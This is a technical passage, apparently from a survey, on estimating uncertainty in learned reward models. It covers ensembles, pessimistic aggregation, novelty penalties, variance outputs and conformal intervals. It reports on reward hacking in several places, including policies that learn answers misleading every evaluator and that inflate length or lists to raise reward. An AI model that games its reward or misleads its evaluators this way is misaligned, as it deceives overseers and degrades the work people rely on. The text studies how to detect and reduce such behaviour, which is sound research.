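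AVRIL's weakness is that it learns only a single Q function. Many different policies may be consistent with a few demonstrations, and each implies different rewards. Tying the rewards to one Q function leaves out this source of uncertainty, so the reward variance comes out too small. QVIRL, the method introduced in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learns a distribution over Q and derives the rewards from it:

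r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (expected maximum of Q in the next state).

The researchers compared QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of five steps. The worlds were small enough to sample the true posterior for reference. A well-calibrated 90% interval should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. QVIRL's intervals contained it in 90.1% of states and the reference sampler's in 88.8%, but AVRIL's contained it in only 52.1%, even after the researchers had tuned the strength of AVRIL's link between rewards and Q on separate gridworlds. The posterior returned to the prior if the link was too weak and collapsed toward a single value if the link was too strong.

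The overconfidence also affected behavior. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, policies based on the mean reward scored 71 with QVIRL and −22 with AVRIL. When the methods were used to choose where to request further demonstrations, AVRIL stopped improving after about ten requests.

Five demonstrations of five steps visit at most 25 of the 64 states, so most states in this test were unseen. But each state had its own reward with its own prior, much like a separate indicator feature for each terrain. This makes it much easier to stay uncertain about unseen states than with a network that reads images.

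In continuous environments, QVIRL fits its distribution only at the demonstrated states and any extra states the engineer provides. Elsewhere, the network extrapolates the variance. The network outputs the logarithm of the standard deviation of Q. If it is a ReLU network, this logarithm is eventually linear in α, by the argument of Hein and colleagues, so the standard deviation grows exponentially or shrinks exponentially toward zero. The researchers recommend training on extra states, for example from trial runs of the learned policy, where the method can pull the reward distribution back toward the prior. This can keep the reward for lava uncertain if a trial run reaches lava or the engineer thinks to include it.

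## Disagreement among several reward models

Most of the neural network methods so far start from one trained network and estimate how far its weights could move without making it fit the data much worse. An ensemble avoids that calculation. The engineer trains several reward models separately on the same human data, varying only random choices such as the starting weights, and treats the spread of their scores as epistemic uncertainty. The models should then agree about grass and dirt but differ about lava.

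*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) describes each network as a sample from something like a posterior, whose prior is implicit in the training procedure. So whether the networks disagree about lava depends on that procedure and on the features or layers they share.

### Where the members' differences come from

Random starting weights are the simplest source of differences between members. Suppose each member is a copy of the indicator learner from the lava example, with its three weights starting at independent random values with a standard deviation of 1. Training moves the grass and dirt weights until they match the ratings, but no rating affects the lava weight, so it stays where it started. The members' predictions for lava therefore have a standard deviation of 1, the same as the exact posterior. With color features, the ratings determine both weights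 wherever they started, so every member predicts about +0.4 for lava, and training more color learners would not produce disagreement.

The hidden unit that responds only to lava works the same way. If each member draws the unit's two weights at random with a standard deviation of 1 and never updates them, the ensemble's standard deviation for lava is 0.71. This matches the exact posterior, whereas the Laplace approximation gave 0. Weight decay would remove this disagreement by pulling the weights toward zero, but *RewardUQ* describes an ensemble with a penalty that pulls each member toward its own random starting point instead. However, its members are small networks that all take the same language model's embedding as input, so each member gives the same reward to any two responses with the same embedding.

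Members can also disagree because each trains on a random resample of the human judgments, which reproduces the uncertainty that comes from having few or noisy ratings. Color learners trained on resamples of 100 ratings per terrain would disagree about lava with a standard deviation of about 0.22, the same as the posterior's. But resampling creates no disagreement where there are no data. For example, if the indicator learner's lava weight starts at zero in every member, training leaves it there.

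Reward models for chatbots usually start from a pretrained language model. Developers replace its last layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a single number, then fine-tune the network on human comparisons. Members of an ensemble built from the same pretrained model therefore start with identical weights in every other layer. To get more variety in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each model five times. Few developers could afford to pretrain a large model five times.

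### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the members' scores r₁, …, r_k into one reward:

```
mean:       m = (1/k) · sum of r_i
minimum:    smallest r_i
penalized:  m − λ · (1/k) · sum of (r_i − m)²
```

The mean of the reward models' scores isn't a pessimistic estimate. If one of five models overrates a response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, and a policy can exploit that. The minimum score doesn't change as long as some other model scores the response correctly. The penalized rule subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from the mean, and the engineer has to choose λ.

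Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so each member can add its own constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt. If one member's constant is −10 and the others are near zero, that member will almost always give the lowest reward, and an ensemble that takes the minimum will behave like a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each comparison, which keeps every member's rewards centered near zero.

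In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three rules from one worst-case problem. Let p be the distribution of a response's reward, for example the members' scores with equal weight. An imaginary adversary replaces p with a worse distribution Q, but pays β times the KL divergence from p to Q, a measure of how much Q differs from p. (This β has nothing to do with the reliability of human choices.) The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

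```
effective reward  =  min over Q of  ( E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) )
```

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero shows that the adversary multiplies the probability of each reward by exp(−r/β), which shifts weight toward low rewards. Substituting this back gives the value:

```
Q*(r)              =  p(r)·exp(−r/β) / C,   where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]
KL(Q*‖p)           =  −E_Q*[r]/β − log C
effective reward   =  E_Q*[r] + β·KL(Q*‖p)  =  −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]
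```

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², then C = exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²), and the effective reward is

μ − σ²/2β.

This is the penalized rule with λ = 1/2β. As β grows, the penalty for changing the distribution increases, so the adversary changes it less and the formula tends to the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum.

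The table applies the rules to three cases with five members each. In the middle case, the members' scores for lava are +1.0, +0.8, +0.6, +0.4 and −0.8, with a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4.

| Rule | Dirt, all members at +0.1 | Lava, members disagree | Lava, all members at +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Exact formula, β = 1 | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.40 |
| Gaussian formula, β = 1 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
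| Exact formula, β = 0.1 | +0.10 | −0.64 | +0.40 |
| Gaussian formula, β = 0.1 | +0.10 | −1.60 | +0.40 |
| Minimum | +0.10 | −0.80 | +0.40 |

At β = 1, the robot still prefers lava to dirt, although one member gives lava a strongly negative score. At β = 0.1, it avoids lava, but the Gaussian formula gives a value far below any member's score, which Hahami and colleagues call over-pessimistic. They still recommend the formula as a default because a few members provide little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

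They also suggest setting β equal to the coefficient that RLHF already uses to penalize departures from the original language model, so that engineers no longer have to tune λ. They acknowledge that β and this coefficient need not be equal. In a parallel derivation without an adversary, they average over the uncertain reward and get μ + σ²/2β. Uncertainty then makes a response more attractive, so the pessimism comes entirely from the assumed adversary.

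Every rule gives the same reward in the last column. If all members assign a reward of c, then C = exp(−c/β), and the effective reward is c for any β. The median and any weighted average are also c. No rule of this kind can correct an error that all members make equally, so the usefulness of an ensemble depends on how often its members' errors differ.

### Caution in small networks

Mohammedalamen and colleagues got an ensemble to behave cautiously without telling it which actions were safe. Their agent saw images of handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Naming the right digit earned a reward of 1, naming a wrong one earned 0, and the eleventh action, in effect asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training on digits, the agent saw images of clothing and letters.

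The researchers trained 2,000 reward networks with different starting weights and data orders. Their planner repeatedly draws N networks, finds the k networks under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy against those. With k = 1 and N = 20, the resulting policy chose the help action on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but on only 2% of new digits. A policy based on a single network chose it on about 2% of the clothing images. When the cautious policy labeled a letter as a digit, the letter usually looked like a digit, as o and s do.

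These figures come from planning for one image at a time. When a single policy had to cover all the clothing images, it asked for help on only 29% of them. The worst-case network was then the one that gave the lowest reward on average across the images, and it might have overestimated the reward for any particular image. Inverse reward design had the same problem when it used one worst-case sample for a whole trajectory.

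The agent's caution also depended on the networks agreeing about rewards they had never observed, such as the reward for asking for help with a picture of a boot. Because help always earned 0.25 in training, the networks learned to ignore the image when predicting the reward for help, so they all predicted the same value for the boot. This prediction was sensible, but the networks would have agreed just as closely if asking for help with clothing had been harmful. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the training images, the networks did not learn that help had a constant reward, and robust planning no longer produced caution.

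In a driving gridworld, the agent trained with obstacles only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles appeared on the road, the more pessimistic policies drove more slowly and hit fewer of them. Some networks in the ensemble had generalized the penalty for hitting an obstacle from the ditch to the road, while the average reward function still favored driving fast. This is close to what the ensemble position predicts. However, the gridworld was tiny, and the planner had an exact model of how the car moves.

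In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a different kind of benefit. Their gridworld has two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. They trained one agent while the reward model was still learning from simulated comparisons, then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

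With a single reward network, many of the new agents did much worse than the first agent, and some earned almost nothing. The first agent had mostly stayed inside, so the data contained little about the outer room. The network wrongly assigned high rewards to some cells there, and a new agent could settle on one of them. With a five-member ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as the first one.

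However, the ensemble's reward was simply the mean of the members' normalized outputs, so the improvement came from averaging and did not use disagreement. Suppose there are 50 unseen cells, and each network gives each cell an independent random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the 50 rewards then averages about 2.2 for a single network, but about 1.0 for the mean of five. If a cell in the inner room is worth 1.5, a new agent would usually leave it under the single network's reward and stay under the ensemble's.

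Averaging only brings the rewards of unfamiliar states closer to the average that the training procedure produces, though, so those states can remain attractive. A robot that averaged many indicator learners would still prefer lava to grass.

### Language models that share their pretraining

In 2023, Coste and colleagues obtained encouraging results with ensembles of five reward models, using small language models. In place of people, a reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the training comparisons and graded the final responses. The ensemble members differed only in the starting weights of their output layer and the order of their data. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles raised the final score by about 30% over single reward models, and by about 75% when the researchers deliberately flipped a quarter of the labels. With the flipped labels, responses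 chosen by the mean eventually got worse as N increased, while those chosen by the minimum or the penalized rule did not.

With flipped labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold during reinforcement learning when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the penalized reward. Training on the mean moved the policy toward responses that some members overrated, and penalizing disagreement prevented most of this. Neither the minimum nor the penalized reward completely prevented reward hacking in reinforcement learning, but adding a small penalty for departing from the original model did. With a single reward model, the penalty for departing had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered.

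This setup may have favored ensembles, because randomly flipped labels contain no pattern that several members could all learn, whereas human raters have consistent biases. The two best-known negative results both used comparisons made by human raters.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models identifies the comparisons that the ensemble gets wrong. The models judged summaries of Reddit posts. They shared a pretrained language model, but each had its own random last layer and its own resample of the data. To measure errors precisely, the researchers trained another reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. Across pairs of summaries, the rank correlation between disagreement and the ensemble's error was 0.25 with three members and at most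 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variance in error.

The weak signal was of little use for choosing which comparisons to label. In each active-learning run, the algorithm picked 4,096 comparisons, each from a random batch of 16. Picking the comparison with the most disagreement gave no significant improvement over picking at random. Neither did picking the one with a predicted preference closest to 50%, which tends to select pairs on which people's answers are noisy. Gleave and Irving note that a similar ensemble method had helped on about three quarters of the robot-control and Atari tasks in earlier work. They suspect it failed here because the ensemble's members started from the same language model and stayed too similar.

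If they are right, fine-tuning needs relatively little human data because the model stays close to its pretrained state, but that closeness also makes the ensemble members alike. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so the problem was specific to the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The study covered only summarization, where random selection may be hard to beat. The correlation was still rising with ensemble size, and Gleave and Irving speculate that thousands of members might be enough.

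### Separate pretraining and shared hacks

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the shared-pretraining explanation. For each task and size, they trained 25 reward models, whose accuracy on ordinary held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both summarization and dialogue. Models overrated each other's top-ranked responses much more when they shared their pretraining.

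Separate pretraining also made better ensembles. In best-of-N selection on Reddit summaries with the largest members (3 billion parameters), the researchers measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Five members with separate pretraining, mean score | 90% |
| Five members with shared pretraining, mean score | 87.3% |
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |

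A larger reward model trained on the same human data decided the wins, so it may have had some of the same biases. A separate language model that had not seen the data also favored ensembles over single models, but its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-N selection on dialogue. The aggregation rule mattered little, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. More pessimism would therefore probably not have been a simple fix.

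About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human dialogue data were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up roughly half of the answers from policies trained with three of the five ensemble members, and from the policy trained with the ensemble of separately pretrained models. When trained to summarize, the policy wrote summaries twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the original post. When trained for factual accuracy, it wrote very short summaries and left out numbers.

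Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that combining the members could not help because all of them treated these changes as improvements. Every member showed the same trend for summary length and missing numbers. The evidence on lists is slightly less clear, because the effect was presumably weaker for the other two members and the ensemble in this analysis used the mean of the members' rewards. A more pessimistic rule might have favored lists somewhat less.

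### Why the members extrapolate alike

They argue that ensemble disagreement is not distance-aware, meaning that it doesn't reliably increase with distance from the training data. Members tend to disagree about responses of nearly equal quality, because small differences in training can change which response each member prefers. Far from the training data, they may all extend the same learned trend. Reinforcement learning moves the policy away from these near-ties and toward responses that get high scores, so it can reach regions where the members agree on a wrong score.

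For example, people in the summarization data preferred slightly longer summaries on average. Suppose five members have learned that each additional 100 characters adds about 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across members. For a summary 5,000 characters longer than usual, they predict an average gain of 5 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so subtracting two standard deviations still leaves a gain of 4. The disagreement grows with distance, but the predicted reward grows in proportion, as it did along a ray in the ReLU networks. If the members had learned identical slopes, they would not disagree at any length.

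Separate pretraining helps when a mistake depends on random initialization or the sample of text. It helps much less when the human data or the task leads any network to the same shortcut. For example, very short summaries contain few claims that could be false, so any model that scores factual accuracy is likely to reward them. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other methods have the same weakness, including dropout and epistemic neural networks, which represent a distribution over reward functions within a single model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses an epistemic neural network to decide which comparisons to collect.

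### Shared errors in theory and in recent tests

The best formal case for averaging is a theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, May 2026). It concerns a language model trained as well as possible on the mean of n reward models, with a penalty for departing from the original model. As n grows, the trained model's expected true reward approaches what training on the true reward would achieve, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward models are independent draws whose average is the true reward for every response.

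Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic biases to future work, but the assumption that reward models have none is least plausible in unseen states. The indicator learners' starting weights for lava average to zero, so an ensemble of them is unbiased only if lava's true reward is zero. Adding members would make the estimate more stable but not more accurate.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the two kinds of error. In their simplest model, the error of member j on a response is c + u_j, where all J members share c and the u_j are independent. Then

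```
variance of the mean's error  =  Var(c) + Var(u)/J
expected disagreement         =  Var(u) · (J − 1)/J
```

Adding members removes the independent errors but not the shared error c, and the members' disagreement can't be used to estimate the size of c. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can reveal the shared error without further assumptions. The scores are the same whether lists really improve answers by some amount or every member overrates lists by that amount. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases, such as new human judgments of lists or an automatic check of whether an answer is correct.

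Afrin and Shihab also estimated how much independent information real ensembles contain. Averaging four members reduced the variance of the error about as much as averaging 1.5 independent members would. This corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the members' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true number of equivalent independent members may be higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors that all the members share.

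In another test, five reward models selected among 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems. The answers came from a weak language model, and only about 3% were correct. Selecting by the mean of the five scores found a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single model and 10.8% for the minimum score. None of the other rules differed significantly from the mean. Compared with the average single model, using all five added 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). So ensembles still help a little, but there is little evidence that being pessimistic when the models disagree helps more than averaging alone.

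*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on math problems using the combined judgments of several models as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had when the model evaluated itself. The policy had apparently learned to write answers that misled all the evaluators.

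Disagreement can rise as responses get closer to the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained with different degrees of caution about departing from their starting model. It measured how far each policy's responses were from the average training example in one reward model's internal representation. The more cautious policies produced responses closer to the training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them more. Both trends held across all the training settings, so ranking the policies by disagreement would have reversed their order by distance. However, distance from an average is a crude measure of novelty and a poor guide to individual responses.

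## Measuring novelty separately from reward

When all the members of an ensemble make the same error, measuring their disagreement does not reveal it. Some researchers therefore don't expect a reward model to detect when its estimates are unreliable. They compute a separate novelty score that measures how much an input differs from the training data. The system then lowers the reward of novel inputs or asks a person about them.

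A novelty score requires only examples of familiar inputs, no human judgments, and it need not shrink as ratings of familiar things accumulate. After 10,000 ratings each of grass and dirt, the color learner mistakenly gives lava a reward of +0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.022, and more ratings of grass and dirt would only reinforce the error. Suppose the robot also computes a crude novelty score, each terrain's average squared distance in color from the rated examples. Grass and dirt each get 0.25 and lava gets 1.25, however many ratings there are. If the robot subtracts λ times this score from the reward, lava falls below dirt when λ exceeds 0.3 and below grass when it exceeds 0.6.

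### The caution method

Some reinforcement learning methods reward novelty to encourage exploration. Random network distillation (RND) trains a predictor network to match the outputs of a network with fixed random weights. The predictor is less accurate on inputs unlike those it has trained on, so the agent gets a bonus where the error is large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) turns this bonus into a penalty to reduce reward hacking in best-of-N selection.

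They also replaced the random target with T(x, y), the representation that a frozen reward model computes from a prompt x and a response y at its tenth layer. The predictor P learns to match T on typical responses from the language model. The system then picks the response with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ·‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².

A toy example shows where the error comes from. Suppose the reward model's representation is a single number, max(0, green − red), which is 1 for grass and 0 for both dirt and lava. A linear predictor trained on grass and dirt learns green − red, which is correct for both but gives −1 instead of 0 for lava, a squared error of 1. A predictor with a ReLU unit could learn the target exactly, and its error on lava would be 0.

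The method therefore needs a predictor that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues found that predictors with the reward model's own architecture had about half the training error of simplified ones. But on math problems with 512 responses to choose from, they led to accuracy between 78.4% and 80.2%, while the simplified predictors led to accuracy between 81.3% and 82.2%.

In the main experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the responses and a small open reward model scored them. The researchers trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They also tested it on MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning tasks. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct at N = 512:

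| Test set | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Novelty score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% at a smaller N and got worse as N grew. The penalty prevented most of this decline and raised the peak to 82.6%.

### Why the novelty score did better alone

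The last column shows results from selecting the response that the predictor rates most typical, without using the reward model's scores. The predictor was trained only on answers to school math problems. On BigBench-Hard, this method was right twice as often as the combined score, so including the reward did harm. The best option here was to discard the rewards altogether, whereas a well-calibrated penalty would lower only the unreliable rewards and keep the useful ones.

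The novelty score also seems to carry some information about quality. Choosing responses by it reached 22.1% accuracy on BigBench-Hard, while a random response was correct at most about 17.3% of the time. That limit is the reward model's best accuracy at any N, including N = 1, where all three methods have the same accuracy because there is only one response to choose.

Formatting probably explains part of this. The GSM8K prompt asks for the final number on a marked line, and Yu and colleagues note that many responses contain the right answer but don't follow the format. Responses without the marked line are atypical, so the penalty filters them out. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 responses was a long, wrong calculation about laundry that lacked the marked line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. A simple rule that rejected misformatted answers might have achieved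 much of the same gain, but the comparisons don't include one.

### Whether the prediction error is a separate quantity

Yu and colleagues also prove a theorem about a linear model. Each response is a list of features drawn from a Gaussian distribution centered on zero. The predictor's training data lie in a subspace V, and the learned reward is correct there. Outside V, it can be wrong in any direction, while the true reward doesn't depend on the features outside V.

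Let ρ be the standard deviation of the reward model's error divided by that of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-N then achieves 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the best available reward, or 71% if ρ = 1. With a suitable λ, the caution method's shortfall has an upper limit that doesn't depend on N. Because the best available reward grows roughly like √(2 log N), the shortfall as a fraction of that reward tends to zero as N grows.

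The assumption about features outside V excludes the most important lava cases. With indicator features, lava and a pot of gold each lie entirely outside V, so the theorem applies to them only if their true reward is zero. The theorem does cover a reward model that assigns value to irrelevant novelties, such as odd formatting. In this linear model, the true reward from best-of-N also keeps rising with N, so the model does not reproduce the decline seen in the experiments.

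The guarantee may also require a very large N. Suppose there are 100 independent features outside V, each with variance 1, and the true and erroneous weights both have length 1. The limit on the shortfall is then at least 8, while the best of 512 responses has a true reward of only about 3. The limit becomes informative only when N is well above 10¹⁴. With so many features, the part outside V has a length of about 10 for almost every response, so the penalty barely differs between them.

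The theorem uses a random target, as in ordinary RND. In the linear case, the error approximates the length of the part of a response's features outside V. That length squared is the variance that a Bayesian linear model still has after unlimited ratings. Grass and dirt span the whole color plane, so the error for lava is zero, and the penalty gives the color learner no protection there, where it is needed.

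*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, half the expected squared RND error equals the variance of an ensemble. In this limit, the ensemble's variance depends on which inputs people rated but not on the ratings, so it is also a novelty score. A modified random target makes the error match a Bayesian posterior instead. The paper leaves open what happens in networks of ordinary width, which learn their own features.

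Much of the difference between caution and an ensemble must come from the reward model's learned features. With random targets, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9% for any λ, compared with 81.0% for the learned target and 71.2% for the reward model alone in the same test. Yu and colleagues conclude that a useful novelty score requires features that capture what matters for the task.

### Reward models that output a variance

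A more common approach has the reward model output its own uncertainty. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, introduced PURM, which outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation σ for each response. The probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is

∫ logistic(z) · N(z | μ₁ − μ₂, σ₁² + σ₂²) dz,

where N is the Gaussian density with that mean and variance. If the model predicts a choice correctly, a smaller σ makes the observed choice more probable, so training lowers σ. If people choose the response with the lower mean, training raises σ. The network therefore learns a large σ for responses on which people's choices are hard to predict, which is mainly aleatoric uncertainty. No training comparison contains lava, so nothing directly teaches the network what σ to give it.

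The network still outputs a σ for lava, but it extrapolates that value from familiar terrain, so the value doesn't reflect the lack of data on lava. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 1 for grass and 0.5 for dirt, and the network predicts log σ as a linear function of color. Lava's color is twice dirt's minus grass's, so its σ is 0.5²/1 = 0.25, lower than for either familiar terrain. If the standard deviations for grass and dirt were swapped, lava's σ would be 2.

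Sun and colleagues don't use σ directly as the uncertainty. They measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, on average. For two responses the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/4(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

Randomly reversing training labels raised this uncertainty until about half were reversed, and reversing more lowered it. Aleatoric uncertainty should behave this way, because labels that are nearly all reversed are consistent again.

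They also found higher uncertainty on math, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on familiar chat data, while an ensemble gave similar values across all these datasets. This is evidence that the measure also responds to novelty. But the overlap within a dataset also rises when the mean rewards are closer together, even if σ stays the same. With σ = 1, the overlap is 0.61 for two responses whose means differ by 2 and 0.88 for two whose means differ by 1.

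The overlap could fail badly on a response with an extreme score. If its mean is 10 above all the others and every σ is 1, its overlap is close to zero and it gets almost no penalty, while ordinary responses overlap heavily and receive a larger penalty. PURM nevertheless did better than the alternatives in reinforcement learning experiments in 2025. Its best win rate against GPT-4o's answers was 54.7%, compared with 49.1% for an ordinary reward model and 50.3% for the best ensemble. Performance peaked after 960 training steps instead of 640, then declined. Penalizing σ directly worked less well.

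Comparisons alone can't even determine the scale of σ. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that in a standard model with Gaussian rewards, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. They add two labels per response, saying whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal quantiles of the probabilities of exceeding each threshold, then

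```
σ  =  (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)
μ  =  τ₁ + σ·z₁
```

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so μ and σ are both 1.

The variance here represents disagreement among annotators, and penalizing it can be useful. In best-of-N selection, Fang and colleagues got better responses by ranking on a low quantile of the reward instead of the mean. Part of their method's overall advantage may come from the threshold labels, which came from a strong reward model or from language-model judges. Their proof that μ and σ can be determined holds only for the kinds of responses that the data cover, so it doesn't apply to an unseen state such as lava.

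### Quantiles and conformal prediction

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses quantiles instead of a variance. Its reward model, UARM, estimates several quantiles of the human rating for each response and takes the median as the reward. It measures uncertainty as the width of an interval made from the narrowest run of m neighboring gaps between quantiles.

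To set m by conformal prediction, the engineer holds out some rated responses, finds for each one the smallest m whose interval covers the actual rating, and picks an m large enough for about 90% of them. A new interval then contains the true rating with probability at least 90%. The proof requires the new response to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A lava rating that arrives after 100 ratings of grass and dirt is not exchangeable with them.

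To test UARM, Pan and colleagues selected the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured R², the share of the variance in ratings that the predictions explained:

| Dataset | Random half | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

UARM had the highest R² on all three datasets. But the test responses came from the same datasets as the training responses, so the results don't show whether intervals widen in unseen states. R² also depends on each model's accuracy and on how much the ratings vary in the half it selects.

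Pan and colleagues propose using the interval widths in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the mean of a group. In their example, a padded response gets a reward of 20, a good one gets 8, and the group mean is 9. GRPO therefore gives the padded response a weight of +1.66 and the good one −0.15, so training makes the padded response more likely and the good one less likely. Their formula shrinks the weights of uncertain responses but still subtracts the unadjusted mean. If the padded response has a noise standard deviation of 12 and the others have almost none, its weight falls to about +0.20, but the good response's weight also drops, to −0.36. They report no reinforcement learning runs and acknowledge that UARM may be unreliable if the policy's responses move far from the training data.

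Conformal prediction can allow for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but people would still rate any given input in the same way. One of UARM's baselines, weighted conformal prediction, gives each held-out response a weight equal to the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in deployment) / (density of x in training).

The new input also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinitely large. With 99 held-out responses of average weight 1, the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide once w(x)/(99 + w(x)) exceeds 0.1, which happens when w(x) is above 11. Lava has zero density in training, so its weight is infinite and the interval includes every possible reward.

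This is the right answer for lava, but it depends on knowing the ratio, which engineers usually have to estimate, for example by training a classifier to distinguish training inputs from deployment inputs. The classifier needs examples from deployment and features that distinguish lava from the training inputs. Liu, Sun and Zheng saw such an estimate fail when its network was undertrained.

### Distance-aware networks and feature collapse

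The formal case for measuring novelty comes from Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They ask which prediction minimizes the worst-case error if unfamiliar inputs could have any labels at all. For a comparison between two responses, A and B, the answer is

P(A preferred) = P(familiar) · (model's prediction) + P(unfamiliar) · ½.

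A learner needs to estimate whether an input is familiar, but its training labels don't contain that information. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) emphasizes that an ordinary classifier bases its confidence on how far an input lies from its decision boundary. The classifier can therefore be confident about an input that is far from all the training data.

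Liu, Lin and colleagues call a model distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with the average squared distance between an input and the training data, the measure used for lava above. This distance is lowest at the mean of the data, so the color halfway between grass and dirt, which scores 0.125, counts as more familiar than grass or dirt. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel avoids this problem because its variance depends mainly on nearby examples.

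Their method, SNGP, replaces a network's last layer with such a Gaussian process. That layer receives only the network's internal features, so it works only if those features distinguish unlike inputs. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes feature collapse, in which the network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features, so the Gaussian process assigns both the same uncertainty. In the toy example above, max(0, green − red) is 0 for both dirt and lava, so lava gets the same predicted reward and small variance as dirt.

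Training can encourage this. The objective for a Gaussian process on learned features rewards a good fit and penalizes complexity, and moving features closer together can lower that penalty. GPIRL's relevance weights could remove a feature for a similar reason.

SNGP counters collapse by limiting how much each layer can distort distances. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, then

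(1 − c)·‖x − x′‖  ≤  ‖(x + g(x)) − (x′ + g(x′))‖  ≤  (1 + c)·‖x − x′‖.

Two different inputs can therefore never get identical features, but this guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000, which might leave the features of lava very close to those of dirt.

In 2020, SNGP was competitive with ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images and chatbot requests, using only one network. To save computation, it approximates the Gaussian process with random Fourier features, so enough varied training data could remove the variance even for inputs far from it.

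### Unfamiliar is not the same as bad

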